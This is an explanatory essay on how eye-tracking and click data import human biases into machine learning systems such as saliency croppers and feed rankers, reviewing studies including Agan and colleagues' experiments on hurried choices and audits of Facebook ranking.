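# How data on human attention and behaviour carries value judgements into machine learning systems

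## What does it mean for training data to contain a value judgement?

Many machine learning systems learn what to prioritise from records of human behaviour. A program that crops photographs may learn from eye-tracking recordings which part of a picture draws the gaze. A social media feed learns from past clicks which posts to put at the top, and a driving system may learn from human drivers when to brake. Such records are plentiful, and engineers who use them do not have to define "important" or "interesting". But people look and click for many reasons. They choose the top item in a list because it is at the top, favour people who resemble them, and open things they later wish they had left alone. A model that reproduces this behaviour can rank people or things in an order that its users, or the people it ranks, would reject on reflection. We call such a ranking an unwanted priority. Morewedge,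 Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the problem is not technological, because modern algorithms, though accurate, miss what users prefer whenever psychological biases shape the behaviour they learn from.

Skewed data, a skewed model and a causal link between the two each need separate evidence. An eye-tracking study can show that viewers look at some faces longer than at others, but not that a model trained on the data is skewed. If an audit finds that a program is skewed, the cause may be a bug that has nothing to do with viewers.

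### From examples to decisions

In supervised learning an engineer gives a program a large number of pairs. Each pair has an input, say a photograph, and a label, which is the answer the program should give for it. The program (the model) contains adjustable numbers. It produces a guess for each input, a formula called the loss measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training procedure changes the numbers slightly so that the loss falls. Then it repeats the process, over and over. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the aim in one line: find the function $f$ that minimises

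$$E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}[J(f(x),y)]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $J$ the loss, $\hat{P}$ the distribution of examples in the training data, and $E$ the average over those examples. No term represents whether $y$ was worth predicting.

The labels in attention data record where people look and for how long, measured with eye trackers or webcams, or estimated from mouse movements. In one example from *Salient Object Detection* (Borji, Cheng and colleagues, 2014), people looked freely at a photograph for only three seconds while equipment logged their fixations, the pauses in which the eyes rest on one place. Eight of the 22 datasets that paper surveys include eye-tracking data, each from only 5 to 50 viewers. A saliency model learns from such recordings to score every point of a new image by how likely people are to look there, and the scores together form a saliency map.

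Behaviour data record what people do or choose, such as clicks, viewing time, shares, friend requests, or braking in a car. One row in a platform's log might contain a user, a post, the post's position on the screen, and a 1 or 0 for whether the user clicked. "Engagement" usually means the actions that a platform logs in normal use and tries to predict.

A score has no effect until somebody attaches a rule to it, and the rule can turn a small difference in the recorded data into the difference between being included and being left out. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes the basic method that companies use to rank feeds, though the details vary. They take the posts a user has interacted with, build a predictor of what the user will interact with next, and sort the available posts by that prediction. Since users often read only the first few posts, the sorting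 largely determines what they see. A cropping program might keep the part of the picture around the highest-scoring point, a rule known as argmax selection, which takes the top option however small its lead. If two faces at opposite ends of a wide photograph score 0.51 and 0.49, the program keeps the first and crops out the second. A robot that uses a saliency map to decide which objects to examine first will be slow to notice the objects that score low.

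### Where the valuation gets in

The obvious source of a value judgement in training data is the person whose behaviour was recorded. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and limits it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. It also never runs out of milk, which the owner appreciates. The liking for milk and the weakness for crisps look the same in the data, which record only that food was bought and eaten. Prejudice can enter the same way, since people tend to favour their own group more when they act without much thought. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that automatic choices serve people well most of the time, so a designer can't simply discard all data on quick choices.

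The same person would produce different data in different circumstances. People click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this habit, known as position bias, and search engineers used the measurements to improve their rankings. Tiredness is harder to correct for. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research finding that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but know of no system for automating medical judgements that takes fatigue into account. Developers typically don't even collect data on hours worked, so the training set doesn't distinguish readings made by tired radiologists from those made by rested ones. Behaviour also depends on which options people are shown. Nobody clicks on a post that the feed never displayed, so once a model chooses what to display, its output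 shapes the behaviour it will next train on, creating a feedback loop.

The designer then decides what the record stands for. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests standing in for crime and prescribed painkillers standing in for a patient's pain. Saliency research also uses a proxy. For some datasets, researchers used the peak of the human fixation map to decide which object in a scene was the most salient. Borji and colleagues write in their conclusion of detecting "salient or important objects" as if the words were interchangeable, although their introduction lists object importance as a separate research topic. The volunteers had only looked at the scenes, and none had said that what they looked at was important.

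This last step matters because the designer's decision turns a fact about people into a valuation. A warehouse manager deciding how many bags of crisps to stock can reasonably use the pantry's data, because the manager needs to know what people will eat and the data cover that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan likewise concede that predicting engagement raises no problem if engagement is the feed's goal. The problem starts when someone treats the prediction as a measure of what users like.

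### Two posts

Suppose a platform shows two posts to the same audience. Post A explains a change in the tax rules. It gets clicks from 4% of the people who see it, and readers who think it over afterwards rate it 8 out of 10. Post B reports a quarrel between two celebrities. It gets clicks from 9%, and the same kind of readers rate it 3. An accurate click predictor scores A at 0.04 and B at 0.09, so the feed, which sorts by score, puts B first.

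The predictor has made no mistake. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that this is true of feeds in general, because a system that predicts engagement perfectly and then maximises it has succeeded at its task, and that a better predictor may only make matters worse.

What the platform counts decides the order, and there are more than two ways to count:

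| Rule for ranking | Post A | Post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 viewers | 40 | 90 | B |
| Average considered rating | 8 | 3 | A |
| Clicks × rating | 320 | 270 | A, narrowly |
| Clicks × (rating − 5), so that a low rating counts as regret | 120 | −180 | A, by a wide margin |

All four rows use the same people and the same records. The last two rows differ only in whether a rating of 3 means a small benefit or a waste of time, and the click log cannot show which meaning is correct.

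More data does not help either. Suppose the platform had shown each post to only 50 people. About one time in ten, A would get more clicks than B by luck, and the feed would put A, the post that readers value more, on top. With a million viewers, this would almost never happen. The larger sample removes the random error in the click rates, so the feed would almost always put B on top, which is the wrong order by the readers' own standard.

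### Why a better sample does not remove it

Sampling error is the more familiar complaint about training data, and a serious one. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to tell which of twelve collections a photograph came from. Most of the collections had been meant to be as varied as possible, yet the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When they repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The cars differed between collections, with more side views in one and more racing cars in another. Classifiers trained to detect cars averaged 53.4 on a standard accuracy score when tested on the collection they had trained on, but only 27.5 on the others.

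Several kinds of bias can affect an image dataset at once. Selection bias arises when collectors prefer certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways. Negative-set bias arises when the examples of everything else are too narrow. A model learns what a car is partly from pictures of things that are not cars, and if those pictures lack variety, the model becomes overconfident. Borji and colleagues find all three biases in saliency data. The most popular benchmarks favour objects in strongly contrasting colours, and photographers put their subjects in the middle so reliably that a blurred blob at the centre of the image often outscores models built to predict fixations.

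All these are mismatches between a sample and the world, and some definitions of bias cover only such mismatches. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) calls a dataset unbiased if the joint distribution of its inputs and labels matches the real one. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) holds that a real difference between groups, correctly measured on a suitable population, is not a systematic error, however unfair it may be. This use of the word is consistent, but it means that a complete log of clicks on posts A and B would count as unbiased, with B still ranked above A.

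Suresh and Guttag use a separate category, historical bias, for harm that arises "even if the data is perfectly measured and sampled". They illustrate why the distinction matters with an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates job candidates and scores women low, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and every new batch reflects the same assessors' habits.

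Baseball offers a cleaner case because the right answer is written down. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but a chart reprinted by Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows that the zone umpires actually call is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rectangle. A robot umpire trained on every call ever made, with no sampling error, should learn the oval. The robot is hypothetical, so the chart is evidence only about umpires. Still, the example gives a usable test of whether the sample caused a priority. If the priority would remain with a complete record of the same behaviour, the sample was not the cause.

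Sampling flaws and value judgements are not always separate. Photographers centre what they care about, so the bias towards the centre of the image in saliency data is both a flaw in the sample and a trace of the photographers' judgement. Torralba and Efros concede that it makes little sense to speak of a bias-free picture of the visual world without naming the observer and the task.

### Unwanted by whose standard?

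The umpire's standard is the rule book. Most systems have no comparable standard, so the diagnosis rests on an assumption about how things ought to be. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says that historical bias is present when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, although in principle it should not. It adds that one has to assume beforehand whether the variable should depend on that characteristic.

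One candidate is the user's own considered preference, meaning what the person would want with time, information and self-control. Researchers approximate it by asking people or by slowing the choice down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who define preference in much this way, admit in a footnote that nobody can measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean", and researchers dispute how far a system can recover even the approximation from behaviour. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) starts from two facts: people make mistakes even in important decisions, and they differ in what they want. Taking choices at face value leaves the mistakes in, while correcting everyone towards one norm overrides the differences. For example, a fifty-year-old may bitterly regret eating crisps that a teenage athlete eats without a second thought.

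People other than the user also have a claim. Someone whom an automatic crop cuts out of a photograph has a grievance even if every viewer likes the result. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life" and counts content producers, platforms and people who never use the system among those whose values matter. Society at large may also have a view. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion, and answer that the people affected should have a say in the judgement, even where it departs from accurate data. Google raised the share of women in its results.

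These standards can conflict. A searcher who wants an accurate picture of who runs large companies can reasonably object to the adjusted results, while a girl who sees almost only men in the unadjusted results can reasonably object to those. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case. Suppose a user asks for dieting videos, the platform can infer that the user has an eating disorder, and research shows that such videos harm people with that condition. Stray and colleagues leave open whether the platform may refuse the request, and whether it must.

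## What do people's gaze and choices reveal about what they value?

People look at things for reasons that have little to do with liking or importance. For *Psychophysical evaluation of individual low-level feature influences on visual attention*, Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues (2018) built 230 artificial images out of simple patterns and tracked the eyes of 34 people who viewed them. In many of the images, one item differed from its neighbours in colour, size or tilt, and the researchers varied the difference in seven steps, from none to the maximum. Viewers had no personal stake in these patterns, but where they looked still depended on the kind of feature, the amount of contrast, the viewing time, the difficulty of the task and a tendency to look towards the centre.

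Photographers' habit of centring their subjects only partly explains why people look at the middle of a picture. Rahman and Bruce (2015), in *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks*, cite earlier work showing that people look there even when the conspicuous objects are elsewhere. Proposed explanations include biases in eye movement, a viewing strategy that people bring with them, and the laboratory set-up. Faces and printed words also draw the eye, though the evidence on faces is mixed. Miti, Ciaramidaro and colleagues (2025), in *Attentional capture by real and illusory faces*, report that they failed to replicate the capture effect named in their title.

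### Colours that used to pay

Rewards continue to affect what people pay attention to after the rewards stop. In the best-known demonstration, *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), 26 people searched a screen for a red or a green circle among circles of other colours and reported the direction of a line inside it. Correct answers for one of the two colours earned 5 cents on 80% of trials and 1 cent on the rest, and the other colour paid the reverse. Nobody told the participants about this difference.

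After 1,008 such trials, the payments stopped and the task changed. Participants had to find the one odd shape in a display and ignore colour. On half the trials, one of the wrong shapes was red or green. People took 665 milliseconds on average when neither colour was present, 673 when the low-paying colour was there, and 681 when the high-paying colour was there. A second group trained for only 240 trials at double the rates of pay. When 19 of its 24 members came back between 4 and 21 days later, they still showed a similar slowing.

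A delay of 16 milliseconds is small, and the experimenters measured button presses, not eye movements. But they found a sign that attention had gone to a particular place. Responses were 66 milliseconds slower when the target appeared where a high-paying colour had been on the previous trial than when it appeared elsewhere.

It is less clear that the money caused the slowing, and published studies disagree. Anderson and colleagues found no slowing in a control group that trained without trial-by-trial rewards, but the group had only ten members. Sha and Jiang (2015), in *Components of reward-driven attentional capture*, repeated the unrewarded version with 24 students, and the old target colours still slowed them down a day later. When money was added, 48 participants found the better-paid colour faster during training, but afterwards it did not distract them significantly more than the colour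 that had paid little or nothing. Sha and Jiang also point out that the original paper never directly compared its 16-millisecond effect with its 8-millisecond one.

The dispute matters less to someone who wants to use attention data to measure value than it does to psychologists. People still attended to a colour after it had stopped being useful and the experimenters had told them to ignore it, whether money or practice had trained the habit. It is uncertain how long such habits last. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, a follow-up from the same year with more conspicuous distractors, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) found that the extra effect of high reward faded over several hundred trials.

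### Faces, bodies and social attitudes

Social attitudes and perceived threat can also steer attention. Richeson and Trawalter (2008), in *The Threat of Appearing Prejudiced and Race-Based Attentional Biases*, gave White participants a dot-probe task. In this task, a Black face and a White face appear side by side and vanish, and then a dot appears where one of them was. People respond to the dot faster if they were already attending to that spot. Participants who worried most about how others would judge them if they seemed prejudiced turned their attention towards Black faces with neutral expressions when the pair was shown for 30 milliseconds, and away from them when it was shown for 450. Both effects disappeared when the faces were smiling.

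The bias reversed direction within half a second. If gaze behaves the same way, a dataset of first glances and a dataset of total viewing times could support opposite conclusions about the same viewers. This is an extrapolation, because the dot-probe task measures attention indirectly, through response times, and its scores for individuals are known to be unreliable.

In *My Eyes Are Up Here*, Gervais, Holland and Dodd (2013) used an eye tracker to record where 65 students, 36 of them men, looked in pictures of women with varying body shapes. They asked the students to focus on either the women's appearance or their personality. Students focusing on appearance looked more at chests and waists and less at faces, especially when the woman had an hourglass figure. Men were initially more inclined than women to look at the pictures in this way.

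Gervais and colleagues measured how people look at pictures when asked to consider appearance, so their comparison provides little evidence about how often people look this way unprompted. It does show that gaze on the same kind of picture varies with what the viewer is trying to do, and that purpose is usually unknown when people look freely at a photograph.

### How looking enters a choice

People's choices are linked to where they look, so choices may not be safer evidence of what they value than glances, even though picking one snack over another does express a preference. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, asked 39 hungry students to rate 70 foods from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat them. The students then made 100 choices between pairs of foods they had rated zero or higher, taking as long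 as they liked, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. At the end, each student ate the food chosen in one randomly selected trial. The students picked the food they had rated higher only 78% of the time.

To explain the pattern, the researchers adapted the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how people make quick decisions. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total, $V$, starts at zero and changes every millisecond. If it reaches +1 the person chooses the left item, and if it reaches −1 the right. In the attentional version, the rate of change depends on where the person is looking. While the eyes are on the left item,

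$$V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(r_{left} - \theta\, r_{right}) + \varepsilon_t$$

and while they are on the right item,

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + d\,(\theta\, r_{left} - r_{right}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_{left}$ and $r_{right}$ are the person's own ratings, $d$ sets the speed, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The parameter $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of whatever the person is not looking at. If $\theta$ were 1, where the person looked would make no difference. The best fit to the students' data was $d = 0.0002$ per millisecond, $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\theta = 0.3$, so an item counted for 30% of its rating while the person was looking at the other one.

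If a student rates two foods equally, at 5, the total drifts upwards by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007 per millisecond while she looks left, and downwards at the same rate while she looks right. If she looks left for 600 milliseconds and right for 300, the left food ends up ahead by 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21 on average, about a fifth of the way to a decision. Over those 900 milliseconds, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √900 = 0.6. If we ignore the barriers, the left food is ahead at that moment 64% of the time, although she likes the two equally.

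The same looking times give different results for other pairs:

| Rating, left | Rating, right | Average lead for left | Chance that left is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.21 | 64% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.11 | 58% |

In the last row, the food she likes less is ahead. If she had divided her time evenly between the two, the food she likes more would have led by about 0.12.

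In this experiment, where the students looked first was mostly a matter of habit. They looked left first on 74% of trials, and their first look landed on the better-liked food no more often than chance would predict. Students who looked left first more often also chose the left food more often, with a correlation of 0.38. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that reading direction could in this way produce a cultural bias in choice, and may help explain why space at the top left of a shelf or screen is worth more.

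### Does looking cause the choice, or follow it?

The model assumes that looking affects choosing, and a good fit doesn't prove the assumption. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence cannot establish causation. A better test is to direct people's attention and see whether their choices change. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) did this in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* for judgements about what people saw rather than what they liked, and the choices shifted as the model predicts.

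*Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of consumer choices between two options, in which steering attention typically shifted the probability of a choice by only about 2–4% from a baseline of 50%. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with a model in which unseen items lose 70% of their value.

Their reanalysis of the 2010 food data suggests where the discrepancy comes from. In the attentional model, looking matters more when both foods are well liked, as the table's first three rows show. People's tendency to choose the food they looked at last should therefore grow with the foods' combined rating, but in the data it did not. The model also implies that when people choose the food they had rated lower, they should have spent an especially large share of their looking time on it, because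 the extra looking has to make up for the lower rating. Neither the 2010 data nor six other datasets from similar experiments showed a significant difference of this kind.

Zylberberg and colleagues therefore tried the opposite model, in which people decide, look at the item they have chosen, and only then press the key. Looking has no influence on the choice. This model reproduces the link between the last look and the choice, and it fits the finding that people looked even more towards the chosen food after the key press. But it can't explain why, when students looked only two or three times before choosing, a longer first look at a food made them more likely to choose it. A hybrid of the two models failed some of the same tests. The researchers conclude that gaze before a choice probably both influences the choice and reflects a decision already made.

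I think the causal effect is real but much smaller than the worked example suggests. Even so, gaze is not a good measure of value. If people look at an item because they have already chosen it, gaze data from the final second before a purchase will predict the purchase very well but add no information about value beyond what the purchase itself provides.

People sometimes look longer at the option they like less. Zylberberg and colleagues note from earlier studies that when experimenters ask people to name the item they want less, they look more at that item. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* adds that people usually choose what they look at longer, but that the pattern reverses for things they find unpleasant. For example, the longer people look at a plate of spoiled food, the less likely they are to pick it.

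### What people point to when asked

Even if gaze is a poor guide to value, it might be a fair guide to what people would call noticeable. Rahman and Bruce tested this using photographs for which other researchers had already gathered responses. One hundred people had marked the most salient spot in each picture. Others had their eyes tracked while they looked freely, searched for a named object, or judged which half of the picture was more salient.

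The comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a spot people marked has a higher value on a map than a spot they did not mark. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Maps made from free viewing predicted the marks with an AUC of 0.84 at best. Maps from people judging the two halves did slightly better, at 0.87, and maps from people searching for an object did slightly worse, at 0.81.

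So looking and pointing agree fairly well, though probably in part because fixations and interesting objects both tend to be near the middle of the picture, which the score doesn't correct for. Rahman and Bruce tested twelve saliency programs against both kinds of data, using a version of the score that does correct for this. All twelve matched the marked spots better than they matched free-viewing fixations. The researchers think the marks contain less noise from the mechanics of eye movement.

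Those hundred people, however, were asked about salience, and both a clown and a bright warning triangle on an empty road are salient. They might have pointed somewhere else if asked which person in a photograph matters most, or whom a crop should keep. The AUC of 0.84 for "most salient" is not evidence of how they would have answered those questions.

### Fast choices and considered ones

A common reply is that the problem is quick, unthinking behaviour, and that a designer who could separate it from careful behaviour could accurately measure what people value. Psychologists have long distinguished automatic choices, which people make fast and with little thought, from deliberate ones. Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels System 1 and System 2 for these, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example of a pantry owner with a weakness for crisps relies on the same distinction.

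The division between automatic and deliberate thinking is useful as a rough description, but harder to defend as a claim about two separate mechanisms. Automatic processes are supposed to be fast, effortless, unintended and hard to control, all at once. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that these properties often don't occur together. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear on purpose and with almost no effort. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the division in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, largely accept this objection. They define the division more narrowly, by whether a process needs working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.

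Hurrying people doesn't reliably bring out different values either. A much-cited experiment from 2012 found that people contributed more to a shared pot of money when they had to decide within ten seconds. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 replications. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the delayed group, whereas in the original it contributed 8.6 points more. About two-thirds of the hurried participants had missed the deadline. Leaving them out brought the effect back, but it also meant comparing people who happen to decide quickly with everyone else.

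This null result concerns generosity towards strangers, and time pressure may well matter more for other choices, including those between members of one's own group and outsiders. But it rules out the assumption that speed alone marks a choice as unreflective. The food experiment also casts doubt on that assumption, because students took about 211 milliseconds longer for each point closer the two ratings were, and the drift-diffusion model reproduces this with a single process. A fast click in a log may therefore come from someone acting on reflex or from someone who found the question easy.

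## How does a hurried human choice become a rule in a trained model?

Hurrying may make people favour their own group, but that preference becomes a rule for others only if a model learns it from logged choices and applies it to new cases. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tried to trace this whole process with a theoretical model, experiments on film recommendations, and an audit of two of Facebook's ranking systems. Their main prediction is that a system trained on people's choices will be more biased the more automatic those choices were.

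### A formula for the hurried click

In the model, each post has a utility $u$, which stands for how much the user would value it on reflection. A second number, $g$, is 1 if the author belongs to the out-group, meaning people whom the user sees as belonging to a different group, and 0 if the author belongs to the user's own group. The chance that the user clicks is

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-b\,g)}}$$

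This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. The bias $b$ is larger for fast choices than for slow ones.

A user has a 73.1% chance of clicking on a post with $u = 1$ if its author belongs to the user's own group. If the author belongs to an out-group, the chance is 72.1% when the user chooses slowly ($b = 0.05$) and 66.8% when the user chooses fast ($b = 0.30$). The user values the post equally in all three cases, but a system trained on the fast clicks would assign noticeably lower value to out-group posts.

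The formula is flawed because $b$ multiplies $u$, which lowers the click rate only when $u$ is positive. When $u$ is negative, the "bias" makes clicks on out-group posts more likely. This is the normal case, since $u$ is negative for any own-group post that people click less than half the time. In the film experiments, people chose only 13–19% of the films they saw. A utility of −1.5 gives a click rate of 18.2%, and a bias of 0.30 would raise it to 25.9% for an out-group author. Replacing the multiplication with subtraction, so that the exponent contains $u - b\,g$, lowers the rate to 14.2%, as intended. The rest of the argument works with the corrected formula.

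### Why prediction can widen the gap

To compare rankings, define the ranking gap as the average position of out-group posts minus the average position of own-group posts, counting the top of the list as position 1. If own-group posts sit at position 28 on average and out-group posts at 31, the gap is 3. A larger number means more favour to the user's own group. (The paper subtracts the other way round, which makes favouritism negative and contradicts its own inequalities.)

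Agan and colleagues argue that the gap is smallest if a feed sorts posts by utility, larger if it sorts them by how often people click, and largest if it sorts them by predicted clicks. Biased clicking explains the first increase, but the second is less obvious, because an accurate prediction might seem to just reproduce the clicks.

Nobody has yet clicked on a new post, so the system predicts its click rate from the average for earlier posts with the same recorded features, such as length, topic and the author's group. The prediction leaves out anything these features don't record, such as a good joke.

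Suppose own-group posts have a click rate 0.01 higher on average. Click rates also vary for reasons the model can see, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and for reasons it can't see, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Now draw one own-group post and one out-group post at random. The difference between their actual click rates averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2\,(0.01^2 + 0.05^2)} \approx 0.072$$

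so the own-group post has the higher rate in about 55.5% of pairs. In the predictions the unseen variation is gone. The average difference is still 0.01, but its standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$, and the own-group post comes out ahead in 76% of pairs.

The own-group post wins more often because there is less noise to obscure the average gap between the groups, which has not grown. A feed that sorts by score, like argmax selection, puts the higher score first however small the lead.

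This effect depends on how much of the variation the model's features capture. If we swap the two standard deviations, so that the features capture most of it, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate in 55.5% of pairs and the higher predicted rate in 55.6%. If the gap and the total variation are the same, a model on a large platform that records a lot about each post should therefore enlarge a group difference less than a small model with a few crude features.

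Averaging can also spread a bias to people who don't share it. Suppose one user in ten clicks on out-group posts 10 percentage points less often than on own-group posts, and the other nine click on both equally often. A model that can't tell these users apart will predict a click rate one percentage point lower for out-group posts in everyone's feed, including those of the nine who showed no bias. This is the 0.01 gap in the example above.

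### Films recommended by strangers

For their first experiment, Agan and colleagues recruited 981 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person browsed up to 42 films, three at a time, and chose four, knowing that they would receive a link to watch one of their choices. The reviews were real, but the researchers attached names to them at random ("Amanda A. recommends...") to suggest the reviewer's race and gender. Films recommended under names from a participant's own group were therefore no better on average than the others.

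About half the participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, and their instructions warned that this was not much time. One of them later wrote that the timer brought back the stress of playing a Zelda game. The other participants had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The groups differed less in practice than these limits suggest, as the first spent an average of 3.8 minutes on the task and the second 5.7.

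The second experiment used the same task with 753 white men. A recommender counted as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender, so the out-group was women with Black or Hispanic names. These women made about 15% of the recommendations the men saw.

The researchers then trained two random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one on the choices of 70% of the hurried participants and the other on the choices of 70% of the unhurried ones. Both forests ranked films for the same test group, which combined the remaining 30% from each condition. Their ten inputs included the film's rating, whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and recommender. Even if a commercial system does not record race, it can often infer it from other data.

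The lead for own-group recommendations was as follows, with standard errors (a measure of how far chance is likely to move an estimate) in the last column:

| | Unhurried | Hurried | Added by hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices (percentage points) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 (1.0) |
| Experiment 1, model's ranking (positions) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 (0.5) |
| Experiment 2, people's choices (percentage points) | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 (1.2) |
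| Experiment 2, model's ranking (positions) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 (0.6) |

These numbers come from the paper's regression table. The paper's text gives the lead in unhurried choices in experiment 1 as 1.4 points instead of 0.9, which would make the effect of hurrying smaller.

In the first experiment, as the theory predicts, hurried people favoured their own group more, and so did the model trained on their choices. In the second, hurrying had no detectable effect on people's choices (the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction), but the model trained on hurried choices still favoured the own group more. If we combine the two experiments, giving more weight to the more precise one, we estimate that hurrying added about 1.1 points to people's own-group lead, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.6. So the evidence that hurrying made these participants more biased is weak, even though the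 effect appeared in the models both times.

### A bias that shows up only in the model

Agan and colleagues interpret the second experiment as evidence for the averaging argument, because a bias too faint to detect in people's choices can show up in the predictions of a model trained on them. They support this with a simulation that uses the same gap and standard deviations as the example above. With samples of 500 posts, the average p-value was 0.122 for clicks and 0.015 for predicted clicks. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not differ, so the evidence for a gap looks much stronger in the predictions.

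That certainty is partly unjustified, because the model estimates the group gap from a limited sample and some of the gap it learns is due to chance. A test on the predictions treats the learned gap as exact because the predictions lack the noise that would reveal the uncertainty. If the simulation had contained no difference between the groups, a standard test on the predictions would still have found one about 70% of the time.

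If a model learned its gap between groups by chance, the people it ranked lower would still have a legitimate complaint, but they would be wrong to blame human prejudice, since a larger sample would tend to remove the gap. The tests on the two forests don't rule out that their gaps arose by chance. Agan and colleagues describe a single split of each experiment's participants, so the standard errors for the rankings measure how consistently the resulting forests favoured the own group among held-out participants. They don't measure how much the gap would change if the researchers had trained the forests on different people.

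The result of the second experiment could have a cause other than chance. People in a hurry may pay less attention to genre and ratings. Their choices would then be harder to predict, and a small gap between groups would make up a larger share of what the model can still predict. The ranking would become more biased even if people's bias had not increased. Retraining the forests many times on different samples of participants would help to distinguish this explanation from chance.

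The effect of such a ranking on people's choices is clearer. In a third experiment, 757 white men made hurried choices, some from a randomly ordered list and the others from a list ranked by a model trained on the hurried choices in experiment 2. The model placed own-group recommendations 8.3 positions higher on average, about the same boost as it gave to films in the participant's favourite genre. The own-group lead in choices was 3.5 points larger with the ranked list than with the random one (standard error 1.2). Some of this difference may come from the instructions, because the researchers told only the men with the ranked list that it put the films they would like most first. Agan and colleagues call the combined effect a "double penalty": the ranking makes people less likely to see out-group recommendations, and people choose the ones they do see less often. A platform that trained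 its next model on these choices would create a feedback loop.

### Two ranking systems at Facebook

The audits examined two Facebook systems in everyday use. News Feed ranks posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. Agan and colleagues expected people to react to posts quickly but think harder before adding a friend. In a survey of 300 users, they found that people reported more deliberation about friend suggestions on all nine measures, but the difference on a combined index was only 0.22 standard deviations.

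Between March and October 2020, 662 Facebook users in the US shared their screens with an interviewer in a video call. They went through the first 60 posts in their News Feeds and rated each post by another person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer silently recorded the apparent race of each author. Of these users, 436 also rated how familiar they were with each person in 60 friend suggestions. The researchers then repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, using religion instead of race.

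American participants rated posts from their own group and from other groups about equally. But News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than other posts with the same rating. This was about 70% of the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see a post, which raised it by 1.69 positions.

The table gives the own-group advantage in positions, at equal ratings, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

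| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| US, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.01) | 0.35 (−0.52 to 1.23) |
| India | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.83) |

The measures in India gave mixed results. Own-group posts were only 0.7 percentage points more likely to appear among the first ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the US the corresponding difference was 2.2 points and statistically clear.

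### Was it the speed?

It is better to test the difference between the two systems directly than to infer it from finding a bias in only one, because the test of the other may have been too imprecise to detect a bias. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the own-group advantage in the US is 1.43 positions larger in News Feed, with a standard error of 0.30, which is hard to attribute to chance. In India the difference is 0.96 positions, with a standard error of 0.53, and its 95% interval just includes zero.

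The US participants were 27 years old on average, about two-thirds were women, and 39% described themselves as Asian. When the researchers reweighted the US figures to adjust for this, the interval for bias in friend suggestions became wide enough to include a bias as large as the one in News Feed. The difference between the two systems is therefore solid for the people who took part, but much less certain for Facebook users in general.

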